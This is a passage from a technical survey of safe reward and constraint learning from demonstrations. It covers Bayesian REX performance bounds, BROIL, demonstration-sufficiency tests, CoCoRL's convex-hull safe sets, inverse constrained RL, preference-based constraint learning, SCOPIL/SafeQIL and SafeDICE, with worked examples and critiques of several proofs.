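5. To evaluate a policy, the method runs it 100 times and averages its feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. The policy's return under each sampled reward is $w^\top\Phi_\pi$, and the fifth percentile of these returns is the 95% lower bound.

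With 12 demonstrations there are 66 pairs to compare. A new $w$ can be tested without playing the game, using about $12\times64=768$ multiplications to compute the 12 returns and then evaluating the likelihood formula. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

Rankings can also make up for poor demonstrations. In small random grids, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006 with 30 ranked recordings of random movement, the same as ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with 30 optimal demonstrations. With only two recordings, Bayesian REX did far worse (1.779 against 0.044) because two recordings provide only one comparison.

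### A higher average with a worse tail

A small example shows why the bound uses a low percentile of the returns and not their mean. Suppose a trip's reward depends on the minutes it saves and the number of times the car passes a cyclist too closely. The weights on these two features are equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(0.8,-0.6)$ or $(0.6,-0.8)$. The user has compared two trips without close passes, and preferred the one that saved three minutes to the one that saved none.

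With $\beta=1$, this choice has probability 0.95, 0.92 and 0.86 under the three candidates, so their posterior probabilities are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The comparison provides almost no information about cyclists because neither trip involved any.

A careful policy saves two minutes per trip with no close passes, and a fast policy saves six minutes with six close passes.

| Weights | Posterior probability | Careful policy | Fast policy |
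|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.35 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| $(0.8,-0.6)$ | 0.34 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| $(0.6,-0.8)$ | 0.31 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Mean | | 1.61 | 2.12 |
| Fifth percentile | | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The fast policy has the higher mean, but its lower bound is negative. If the user watches one of the fast policy's trips and ranks it below a trip that saved no time and passed no cyclist closely, the probability of the first candidate falls to 0.3%. The fast policy's mean then drops to −0.60, while the careful policy's mean is 1.30.

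### Policies that do nothing in Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games in 2020. The demonstrations came from a partly trained game-playing program and were ranked by their true scores, which were not given to the learner. Policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Beam Rider they scored over 5,500, compared with 1,332 for the best demonstration.

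The researchers then computed bounds for policies of known quality. Four of these, A to D, came from successive stages of training on the true score. A fifth policy never pressed a button. It scored zero in every game but survived for a very long time in some. If the learned reward is slightly positive at each step, a long run of doing nothing can appear very good. The table compares this idle policy with D, the most trained of the four.

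| Game | Idle policy: mean | Idle policy: 95% bound | Policy D: mean | Policy D: 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

In three games, the idle policy's mean was higher than that of every partly trained policy. The bound corrected this clearly only in Beam Rider. In Breakout, the idle policy's bound was lower than those of B, C and D but still higher than A's, even though A scored some points. In Seaquest, the idle policy's mean and bound were both much higher than those of the partly trained policies. The idle policy's bound there fell to −578.2 after the researchers added one ranked recording of idle play.

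The bound also raised a false alarm about a policy that Bayesian REX had trained for Breakout. The policy scored about 400, while the best demonstration scored 32, but its bound was −370.2. This was probably because the demonstrations never reached the top layers of bricks and so did not show whether hitting them was good. When the researchers ranked one run of this policy above the demonstrations and one idle run below them, the bound became 289.1 for this policy and −13.5 for idling. A user could likewise watch and rank a run of any policy before approving it.

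Longer games often had higher performance bounds even when the play was no better. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a shelter and never fired had a bound of 39.0, while a player who shot only two columns of aliens scored 315 points but had a bound of 25.9. Counting only the first 600 steps of each game reversed the order.

Two ways of estimating uncertainty that need less computation had different weaknesses. Randomly switching off parts of the reward network gave the idle policy a higher bound than all four partly trained policies in three games. An ensemble of five reward networks put the idle policy's bound below those of all four in every game, but in three games it put the bound for D, the best of the four, below the bound for A, the worst.

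These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time, because the learned returns are not measured in game points.

### Choosing a policy with the tail in mind

A bound computed after training can be used to reject a policy but not to improve it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead use the sampled rewards to choose the policy. Their method, BROIL, doesn't use the value at risk, partly because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general.

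The value at risk also does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a policy's return is 5 under 96% of the posterior and −1,000 under the other 4%. Its 95% value at risk is 5, but its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst 5% of cases, is −799.

BROIL chooses the policy that maximises a mixture of the mean and the CVaR:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

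Here $\psi$ is the policy's return, or its return minus the demonstrator's. The objective depends only on the mean of $\psi$ at $\lambda=1$ and only on its tail at $\lambda=0$. In the cyclist example, before the user watches the fast policy, BROIL with $\alpha=0.95$ would choose the careful policy for any $\lambda$ below about 0.83. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear programme over occupancy measures, which a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

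In one test, the policy had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda=0$, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them earlier.

In another test, a robot saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares and avoided red ones. When BROIL measured performance relative to the demonstrator and used a low $\lambda$, it avoided red completely. When it measured return alone, even the most cautious setting took a shortcut through one red square, because white squares might also carry large penalties, and a long detour would then be penalized more than one red square. A user who expects a "cautious" robot to stay off red would need to know which measure BROIL is using.

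*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities. The method scores each practice run under every sampled reward. The part of the update that handles risk then improves the policy only under the rewards where it currently does worst. This takes more computation but no additional practice runs. The paper combines the method with Bayesian REX, which until then could evaluate policies but did not train them to perform well under the least favorable rewards. It reports that the combination outperformed other imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

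### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

The same kind of bound can determine when a robot should stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first put the loss on a scale that people can interpret:

$$\text{normalised loss}=\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

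The normalised loss is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. If the best possible return is 10, a random policy's return is 2 and the robot's is 9, then the robot's loss is 0.125. After each demonstration, the robot samples rewards again and computes the 95% value at risk of the loss. It stops when this value falls below the user's chosen threshold.

On a $5\times5$ grid, the bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. On comparable grids, the bound from Abbeel and Ng's method would need 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised loss of 0.5 and about 1.6 million to guarantee 0.1.

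A simpler rule that stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy was much less accurate. The policy may stay the same only because the last few demonstrations were alike. A rule that tests the policy on held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as the bound but needed more demonstrations. Letting the robot choose where to ask for the next demonstration reduced the number it needed by about 13%.

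Eleven people then taught the robot in two simple simulations, with a threshold of 0.3. On the grid, they demonstrated actions in 22% of the states before the robot stopped, compared with 45% and 64% under the two simpler rules. In the driving simulation, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Users also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

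Trinh and colleagues also propose a version for cases where a trusted policy already exists. The robot stops when it is confident that its own policy improves on the trusted one by a chosen percentage.

Checking after every demonstration gives the robot more chances to stop too early if its prior or choice model is wrong, because at each check a bound computed from a misleading posterior could fall below the threshold. If both are right, the posterior is still correct whenever the robot stops.

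### When the assumptions about the user are wrong

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampling has converged and the rankings are accurate. A missing feature is especially hard to notice. In the cyclist example, suppose the learner's only feature is minutes saved, with a weight of 1. The fast policy then has a lower bound of 6, and no ranking of trips can change it. If the user ranks a fast trip below a slow one, the learner treats this as a mistake. The posterior reflects only how well each candidate reward fits relative to the others, so it can be narrow even when they all fit badly.

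Brown and colleagues respond by learning features from the recordings instead of choosing them by hand, and suggest adding recordings of exploratory play. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

The prior matters most for rare, serious harms, since ordinary demonstrations contain the least information about them. Suppose the reward depends on minutes saved and red lights run, and the prior is uniform over all directions of the weight vector for which saving time is good and running lights is bad. The prior probability that running a light is more than 100 times as bad as losing a minute is then only 0.6%. If running a light saves one minute and $\beta=10$, observing 1,000 stops in a row raises this to about 4%. This is still less than the 5% probability that a 95% bound leaves out, so the bound may fail for a driver who would rather lose two hours than run a red light.

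Brown and Niekum see the prior as an advantage because it lets designers include what they already know. Here, a designer could give more weight to rewards that penalise red lights heavily. But the designer would then supply the most important part of the answer. Brown and Niekum also did not test how different priors affect the bound.

The choice model can also make a bound too optimistic. Brown and Niekum simulated demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. With $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate. With $\beta=50$, they were often lower than the true loss. At $\beta=50$, an action that is worse by 0.2 is about 22,000 times less likely than the best one under the model. A few random actions can then lead the learner to reject the true reward in favor of one under which those actions look like good choices.

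In simulations by Trinh and colleagues, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The people in their study were below that level, making suboptimal choices 14% of the time on the grid and 8% of the time when driving. They suggest estimating each user's reliability before collecting demonstrations, then setting $\beta$ to match.

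Random slips tend to cancel out as demonstrations accumulate, but a consistent error does not. If a driver always misjudges the speed of oncoming cars and pulls out too soon, the learner will infer that the driver prefers small gaps. More demonstrations will strengthen that inference, and adjusting $\beta$ doesn't help much because the driver behaves so consistently.

Even with the right reward, the bound depends on an accurate estimate of how the policy behaves. Bayesian REX estimates this from 100 runs, and its percentile accounts for uncertainty about the reward but not for error in this estimate. A policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of completing all 100 runs without a crash. A policy that might injure a patient must also be run in a realistic simulator before anyone can compute its bound.

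## Inferring shared safety limits from users who want different things

One user's demonstrations contain little information about serious harms, but a group of users who share limits can provide more. Lindner and colleagues model such a group as a constrained decision process with $k$ users, whose rewards and shared cost limits are unrecorded. Given a new reward, the learner must find a policy that does well under it and stays within the limits.

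CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) identifies which policies must be safe if the demonstrators were, then picks the one that is best for the new user. It never infers the demonstrators' rewards.

### Why a shared penalty is not enough

An alternative is to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a penalty for breaking the limits and add it to each new user's reward. But, as in the red light example, a penalty that deters the demonstrators may be too small for someone in more of a hurry. A penalty of 5 deters drivers who would gain 2 by speeding, but not a new user who would gain 20.

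Sometimes no single penalty makes the safe policy optimal for every user, even if the learner knows every reward. Lindner and colleagues prove this with two actions, each allowed at most half the time. For example, if drivers may use each of two roads through a village for at most half of their trips, the only safe policy is to split the trips evenly. One driver likes both roads equally, so an even split is optimal for that driver only if the two roads have equal penalties. Another driver values the second road at 1 more than the first, so the second road's penalty must be 1 higher for an even split to be optimal, and no single penalty can satisfy both conditions.

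### The safe set between the demonstrations

CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$. Like Abbeel and Ng, it describes each policy $\pi$ by its feature expectations $\mathbf f(\pi)$, the expected discounted totals of those features. Its safe set is the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

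Every policy in the hull is safe, and the proof has three steps:

1. Because costs are weighted sums of features, the expected cost of any policy is $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)$.
2. Each demonstrator $\pi_i$ is safe, so $J_j(\pi_i)\le\xi_j$ for every limit $j$.
3. If $\pi$ is in the hull, then $\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Therefore

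$$J_j(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\xi_j=\xi_j$$

The proof works for any weights, thresholds and number of limits. It also doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at pursuing their own goals.

Suppose the first feature measures time spent speeding and the second measures time spent too close to the car in front. One driver tailgates and has feature expectations $(0,4)$, another speeds and is at $(4,0)$, and a third does neither and is at $(0,0)$. CoCoRL accepts a policy at $(1,2)$ because

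$$(1,2)=\tfrac12(0,4)+\tfrac14(4,0)+\tfrac14(0,0)$$

The method rejects a policy at $(3,3)$ because the two totals add up to 6, and no weighted average of the three drivers has a sum above 4. The rejected policy is safe if the true limits are 4 for each feature separately, but unsafe if the true limit is 4 for the sum. All three drivers comply in both cases, so their demonstrations can't show which is true.

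Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and limits makes every demonstrator optimal and that policy unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set that a method can guarantee to be safe from this information alone.

CoCoRL turns the hull's sides into limits, here $f_1\ge0$, $f_2\ge0$ and $f_1+f_2\le4$. It then finds the best policy in the hull by using a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm to optimise the new user's reward within these limits. The inferred limits may differ from the true ones in number and form.

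If the demonstrators are known to be optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the features, some policies outside the hull are provably unsafe. Suppose a fourth driver is at $(3,3)$. This driver's reward must rank their own policy at least as high as the other three, so it cannot give either feature a negative weight. Unless the driver is indifferent between all policies, they would have preferred $(4,4)$, so a policy there must break a limit. With only the original three drivers, the safety of $(3,3)$ remains undetermined even if all of them are optimal.

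### How many users a good policy needs

A safe set can be too small to be useful. For example, it is a single point when there is only one demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues define regret as the best return within the true limits minus the best return in the safe set, and prove that it approaches zero as the number of demonstrators grows. The result holds when the new user's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards and all rewards are weighted sums of the features.

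Such a reward always has an optimum at a corner of the true safe set. If the demonstrators are optimal, each of them shows one of these corners, apart from degenerate cases. If the true safe set has $V$ corners, the regret is zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/V)}{\ln(1-\delta/V)}$$

With four corners and $\delta=0.05$, this requires 349 demonstrators, but a tighter bound on the sum in the proof reduces the number to 30. If a fraction $p$ of users prefer a given corner, the chance that the new user wants it and none of the $k$ demonstrators has shown it is $p(1-p)^k$, which is never more than $1/(ek)$. The sum over four corners is therefore at most $4/(ek)$, which is below 0.05 when $k=30$. However, the number of corners typically grows as $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ limits and $d$ features, so ten limits and ten features could mean around 100,000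 corners.

The corresponding theorem for imperfect demonstrators is much weaker. It assumes they choose safe policies according to a Boltzmann model, and replaces $\delta/V$ in the denominator with $e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$. With $\beta=1$, five features and $\gamma=0.99$, it requires more than $10^{217}$ demonstrators. The proof also treats a probability density as a probability. If policies vary continuously, a noisy demonstrator almost never chooses a policy exactly at a corner, so the regret can approach zero without reaching it.

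### How many trips each user must record

So far, the feature expectations have been exact. In practice, the learner estimates them by averaging over recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, policies in the estimated hull exceed no limit by more than $\epsilon$ if each demonstrator provides more than

$$\frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

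trajectories. For 5 features, 3 constraints, 20 demonstrators, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the logarithm is $\ln1200\approx7.09$. The formula then gives about 177,000 trajectories per demonstrator for a tolerance of 0.1, and about 1,800 for a tolerance of 1. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so these tolerances are 0.1% and 1% of the maximum.

These numbers are too low because the proof appears to omit a square when it applies McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. Suppose a driver's cost is 0 on half of all trips and 100 on the other half. The average over 1,800 trips exceeds its expected value by more than 1 about one time in five, but the proof requires this to happen at most one time in 1,200. With the square restored, the numbers rise to about 3.5 million for a tolerance of 0.1 and 35,000 for a tolerance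 of 1, which would take a driver making two trips a day almost 50 years to record.

If every recorded trip is within the limits on its own, the learner can use each trip as a separate point in the hull and does not need to average them. Otherwise, it can draw a region of uncertainty around each demonstrator's average and accept only policies that would be in the hull wherever the true averages lie within those regions. This restores exact safety with high probability, but it takes much more computation in high dimensions, and the set of accepted policies may be empty.

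The sampling theorem also covers only errors in the demonstrators' averages. Errors in estimating the new policy's feature expectations can make an unsafe policy appear to be inside the hull.

### Testing the method on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on $10\times10$ grids. Each grid had 20 goal cells and 10 restricted cells, with four limits on how often the agent could visit the restricted cells. They compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a reward for each demonstrator and added the average to the new reward. The second split each inferred reward into a personal part and a shared penalty. The third was given the demonstrators' true rewards and inferred only the penalty. A fourth baseline had perfect copies of all the demonstrators' policies and chose the best one for the new reward.

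Across 100 random grids, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their returns approached the highest return a safe policy could achieve as demonstrations were added. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies, not even the one given the true rewards.

When the environment stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as the baseline that copies the best demonstrated policy. This is because a reward that is a weighted sum of the features is highest at a corner of the convex hull, and every corner corresponds to a demonstrated policy.

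The two methods differed when the movement rules changed. The agent took a random action 20% of the time during the demonstrations but always moved as intended in the test. The copied policies visited the limited cells more often than allowed, while CoCoRL stayed safe because it solved the new problem under the limits it had inferred. The safety proof still applies if the costs and thresholds stay the same and the policy's feature expectations in the new environment are in the hull.

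The second experiment simulated a car at a four-way junction. The demonstrators were computer-controlled drivers with different destinations and preferences for speed and heading. They all obeyed four limits, which covered speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies with high returns. Every policy it found in the hull satisfied the true limits. When it found none there, the car stopped before the junction and earned a return of zero. The inverse reinforcement learning policies usually avoided crashes but often broke the speed and distance limits.

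CoCoRL also learned to drive straight from demonstrators who had only turned left or right, while copying the demonstrators performed much worse. In another test, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers, and the car then had to cross among aggressive ones. CoCoRL remained safe, but the copied policies did not.

CoCoRL succeeded at driving straight on because the designers built the hull from only the four features that the limits concerned, and left out the car's destination. If the features had included "goes straight on", every demonstrator would have had a total of zero for it, and CoCoRL would have refused to go straight. The researchers acknowledge that using all the features would require more, and more varied, demonstrations.

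### One bad driver, a missing feature and a rare disaster

The safety proof fails if even one demonstrator is unsafe. Suppose the true limits are 4 for speeding and 4 for tailgating, and a reckless driver at $(8,8)$ joins the three original drivers. The hull now includes unsafe points such as $(6,6)$, three quarters of the way from $(0,0)$ to $(8,8)$. For a user who likes speed, CoCoRL might choose the reckless driver's policy.

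An unsafe driver's demonstration can expand the hull to include unsafe behavior, and demonstrations from safe drivers can't correct this, because adding a point never makes a hull smaller. If each driver has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the probability of including at least one unsafe driver is 18% in a group of 20 and 87% in a group of 200. The implementation makes such drivers especially influential. To avoid redundant points, it repeatedly adds the demonstration farthest from the current hull, so it is likely to include an extreme driver early. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation and leave unsafe ones to future work.

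A missing feature is as serious here as it was for performance bounds. If the features measure only speeding and the distance to the car in front, a policy that drives too close to cyclists can have the same feature expectations as a careful one. The first step of the proof then fails because the true cost depends on something the features don't measure.

In a finite problem, designers can avoid this by using the frequency of each state-action pair as a separate feature, as the grid experiment did. A grid with 100 cells and five actions then has 500 features. But the safe set CoCoRL builds from 20 demonstrators has at most 19 dimensions, so it would exclude almost every policy that isn't a mixture of theirs.

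Even with safe demonstrators and complete features, CoCoRL limits only averages across trips. Suppose the driver at $(4,0)$ speeds briefly on every trip. With $\gamma=0.99$, speeding throughout a trip gives a discounted total of 100, so a policy that does this on 4% of trips and never speeds on the others has the same feature expectations as the driver, and CoCoRL accepts both. In the junction experiment, the thresholds allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps, so a policy could crash and still count as safe.

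Constraining the average is enough to rule out collisions if no demonstrator ever has one, because the hull then requires an expected total of zero. However, when all the demonstrations agree on a feature, the implementation allows a small deviation to help the solver, so collisions are very unlikely but still possible.

### Finding limits from rewards that people pass up

Most other methods for learning constraints assume that the reward is known, an approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). For example, if all drivers want to arrive early but keep avoiding an open shortcut, taking the shortcut probably breaks some limit. ICRL methods typically alternate between finding a high-reward policy under the current limits and tightening the limits where that policy does things the demonstrators don't. They look for the fewest or weakest limits that explain the demonstrations,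 while CoCoRL rules out anything outside the range of the demonstrations.

The search usually requires trying policies that may be unsafe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid these trials by using only safe demonstrations and a model of the environment learned from them. Their method relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best point of a constrained problem under standard assumptions. For a driver who chooses a speed $v$ to maximise $r(v)$ subject to $v\le v_{\max}$, the conditions are

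$$r'(v)=\lambda,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-v_{\max})=0$$

If the driver goes at 50 and would gain reward by going faster, then $r'(50)$ is positive. This makes $\lambda$ positive, so the last condition requires $v_{\max}=50$. If going faster would not increase the reward, we can infer only that the limit is at least 50.

When the form of the limit is unknown, Zhang and colleagues represent it with a neural network trained to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions. They also use the learned model to generate trajectories that are close to the demonstrations but have higher rewards, so nobody has to drive dangerously to provide unsafe examples. The network learns to treat these trajectories as unsafe, since an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them.

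This addresses two weaknesses of CoCoRL. The designer doesn't need to list the relevant features, and the limit applies at every step instead of on average. But the main method assumes a known reward and demonstrators who are at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve their trajectories. If a driver goes at 50 to enjoy the view, the learner would infer a speed limit of 50. That error is cautious, but misjudging the reward can also make the learner miss a limit, because it infers nothing from a driver's restraint if it believes the driver has no reason to hurry.

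Zhang and colleagues analyse mathematically how errors in the learned model affect a limit whose form is known. For the neural network, they report simulated robot tasks in which their method was safer and needed less data than earlier ICRL methods that learn from fixed datasets. Those results don't bound the probability of a violation on a new task.

### Learning limits from comparisons and safety labels

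Users can also judge trajectories that they did not produce. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ask people which of two trajectories they prefer on safety grounds and whether each one is safe. A neural network then learns a cost for each step. As in the preference models described earlier, the difference between two total costs determines the probability of preferring one trajectory. A safety label works as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose learned total is zero:

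$$P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau)}}$$

The learner then treats a policy as safe if its average learned cost is at most zero.

Li and colleagues point out that this can underestimate danger even when the network gets every comparison and label right. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 10, and a policy has nine trips with a cost of 4 for every trip with a cost of 100. The average is 13.6, so the policy is unsafe. The network might give the nine good trips a score of $-6$ and the bad one $+6$. All the rankings and labels are then correct, but the average score is $-4.8$, so the learner classifies the policy as safe.

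Such long tails are common because one failure often leads to others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle, for example, is more likely to be in danger in the next few steps. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin, or dead zone, which trains the network to score unsafe trajectories above some $\delta>0$ instead of just above zero. They prove that, with the same starting point and learning rate, every unsafe trajectory has a higher cost throughout training with the margin than without it.

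This moves the estimate in the right direction, but the proof doesn't show that the change is large enough. In the example, the bad trip needs a score above 54 before the average becomes positive. The learner still approves the policy if the margin is too small, and may reject safe policies if it is too large. Li and colleagues report that their method beat existing ones on both safety and reward in standard simulated tasks. They also prove that the training algorithm converges, but the safety limit it learns could still be too loose.

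Unlike CoCoRL, this method can use unsafe trajectories if people label them correctly. Someone must also collect those trajectories, preferably in a simulator.

### Earning reward while staying close to the demonstrations

A learner can also keep its behaviour close to that of people who respect the limits, without inferring the limits themselves. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) introduces SCOPIL, which maximises a known reward while limiting the policy's divergence from the demonstrators. It also rewards randomness, or entropy, so that the policy doesn't settle too early on one way of doing the task. During training, the weight on imitation rises when the policy diverges too far from the demonstrators and falls when it is close enough.

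SCOPIL uses the divergence from demonstrator to learner because the learner can estimate it from recordings. On the recorded states, this amounts to the usual behavioural cloning loss, which can penalise a harmless delay as much as a crash. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that a policy close to the demonstrators' will be nearly as safe, but they acknowledge that small differences may be harmful and that the method treats the limits only as soft constraints.

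SCOPIL was tested in a simulated maze where the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole, using 40 demonstration games. In the simplest version, the ball had to stay above a line and outside a circle. SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for an ICRL method and 1.99 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that did not account for the limits. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game. The test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how SCOPIL performs in unfamiliar situations.

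In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present their later method, SafeQIL, which is designed for such situations. It trains a second network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent earns the task's reward in familiar states and receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar states, training also discourages the agent from valuing any action more highly than the demonstrator's action in the most similar recorded state. This encourages the agent to return to familiar states after straying.

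Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that the learner can't value actions in unfamiliar states above demonstrated ones, but their proof assumes a yes-or-no test of whether a state is safe. They note that the result may not hold when the test gives a probability, as it does in SafeQIL. Even if it held, it would only compare the learner's value estimates and would not bound the number of safety violations.

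They trained each method on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations per task. The table also includes VICRL, a form of ICRL that uses a probability distribution over possible limits. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Task | SAC, ignoring limits | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
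| Circle inside boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC. The results came from three training runs per method and sometimes varied widely. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73, slightly more than its average. The human demonstrator had no safety violations on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four.

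## Learning from examples of what the user does not want

People often keep records of things that went wrong, such as black-box data from the moments before a car crash or user reports of a chatbot's toxic replies. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses such records to teach a learner what to avoid. The learner has a small set of trajectories marked as unwanted and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. It has no reward or cost labels and cannot try out actions during training. CoCoRL, which builds a safe set from good demonstrations alone, would first need somebody to pick out the good recordings.

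Both the desired and the undesired trajectories usually succeed at the task. In an undesired trajectory, for example, a driver might arrive on time but run a red light.

Training the policy to differ as much as possible from the bad trips would also steer it away from ordinary driving, which makes up most of a reckless driver's trip and which the car still has to learn. Jang and colleagues add that the KL divergence, which measures this difference, has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing it and become unstable.

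### Subtracting the bad trips

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled recordings as a mixture. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that a driver spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, which is the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded behaviour is bad, then

$$d_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{good}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{bad}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\text{good}}=\frac{d_{\text{mix}}-\alpha\,d_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha}$$

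The recordings provide estimates of $d_{\text{mix}}$ and $d_{\text{bad}}$, but nobody knows $\alpha$. SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no negative frequencies:

$$\hat\alpha=\min_{s,a}\frac{d_{\text{mix}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)}$$

Suppose every trip has two steps, one on an open road and one at a red light. The driver stops at the light in three of four unlabelled trips and runs it in the other. The driver also runs the light in a separate trip labelled as bad.

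| Behaviour | Unlabelled trips | Bad trip | Ratio | After subtraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along the road | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stop at the light | 0.375 | 0 | infinite | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Run the light | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.25, which is the true share of bad trips. Each weight is the frequency after subtraction divided by the frequency in the unlabelled trips. Cloning the four trips with these weights gives a policy that always stops, because the one example of running the light has a weight of zero.

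Real tasks have too many states for a table, so SafeDICE trains a classifier, or discriminator, to tell bad recordings from unlabelled ones. Its ideal output is $c=d_{\text{bad}}/(d_{\text{bad}}+d_{\text{mix}})$, which gives the ratio $d_{\text{mix}}/d_{\text{bad}}$ as $1/c-1$. SafeDICE then searches the visit distributions that a policy could produce for the one closest to the remainder. This restriction is needed because estimated frequencies may imply something impossible, such as a car leaving a junction more often than it enters. The search is a convex minimisation that needs only recorded transitions, and it yields the weights for the final cloning step.

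### When the estimated share is wrong

With exact frequencies, $\hat\alpha$ is never too small. It is too large if good drivers also do each thing that bad drivers do, at least occasionally. Let $m$ be the smallest value of $d_{\text{good}}/d_{\text{bad}}$. If the good drivers in the example run one light in ten, $m=0.1$ and $\hat\alpha$ rises from 0.25 to 0.325. SafeDICE then removes all the light-running, including the good drivers' own, so in this example the overestimate makes the learned policy more cautious.

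Jang and colleagues bound this error by $m/(1+m)$, measured as the largest difference between the true and estimated probabilities of any set of behaviours. Their proof has a sign error. In fact $1-\hat\alpha=(1-\alpha)(1-m)$, which means that

$$d_{\text{good}}=(1-m)\,\hat d_{\text{good}}+m\,d_{\text{bad}}$$

The difference is therefore at most $m$, which is slightly larger than the published bound. Both bounds go to zero as $m$ does, so the conclusion still holds.

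The bound doesn't cover classifier errors, and $\hat\alpha$ is sensitive to them because it is a minimum. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives one odd moment in the unlabelled recordings a score of 0.9. The ratio there is 0.11, so $\hat\alpha$ falls from 0.25 to 0.11. The estimated good driver would then run 16% of red lights, compared with 25% in the unlabelled recordings.

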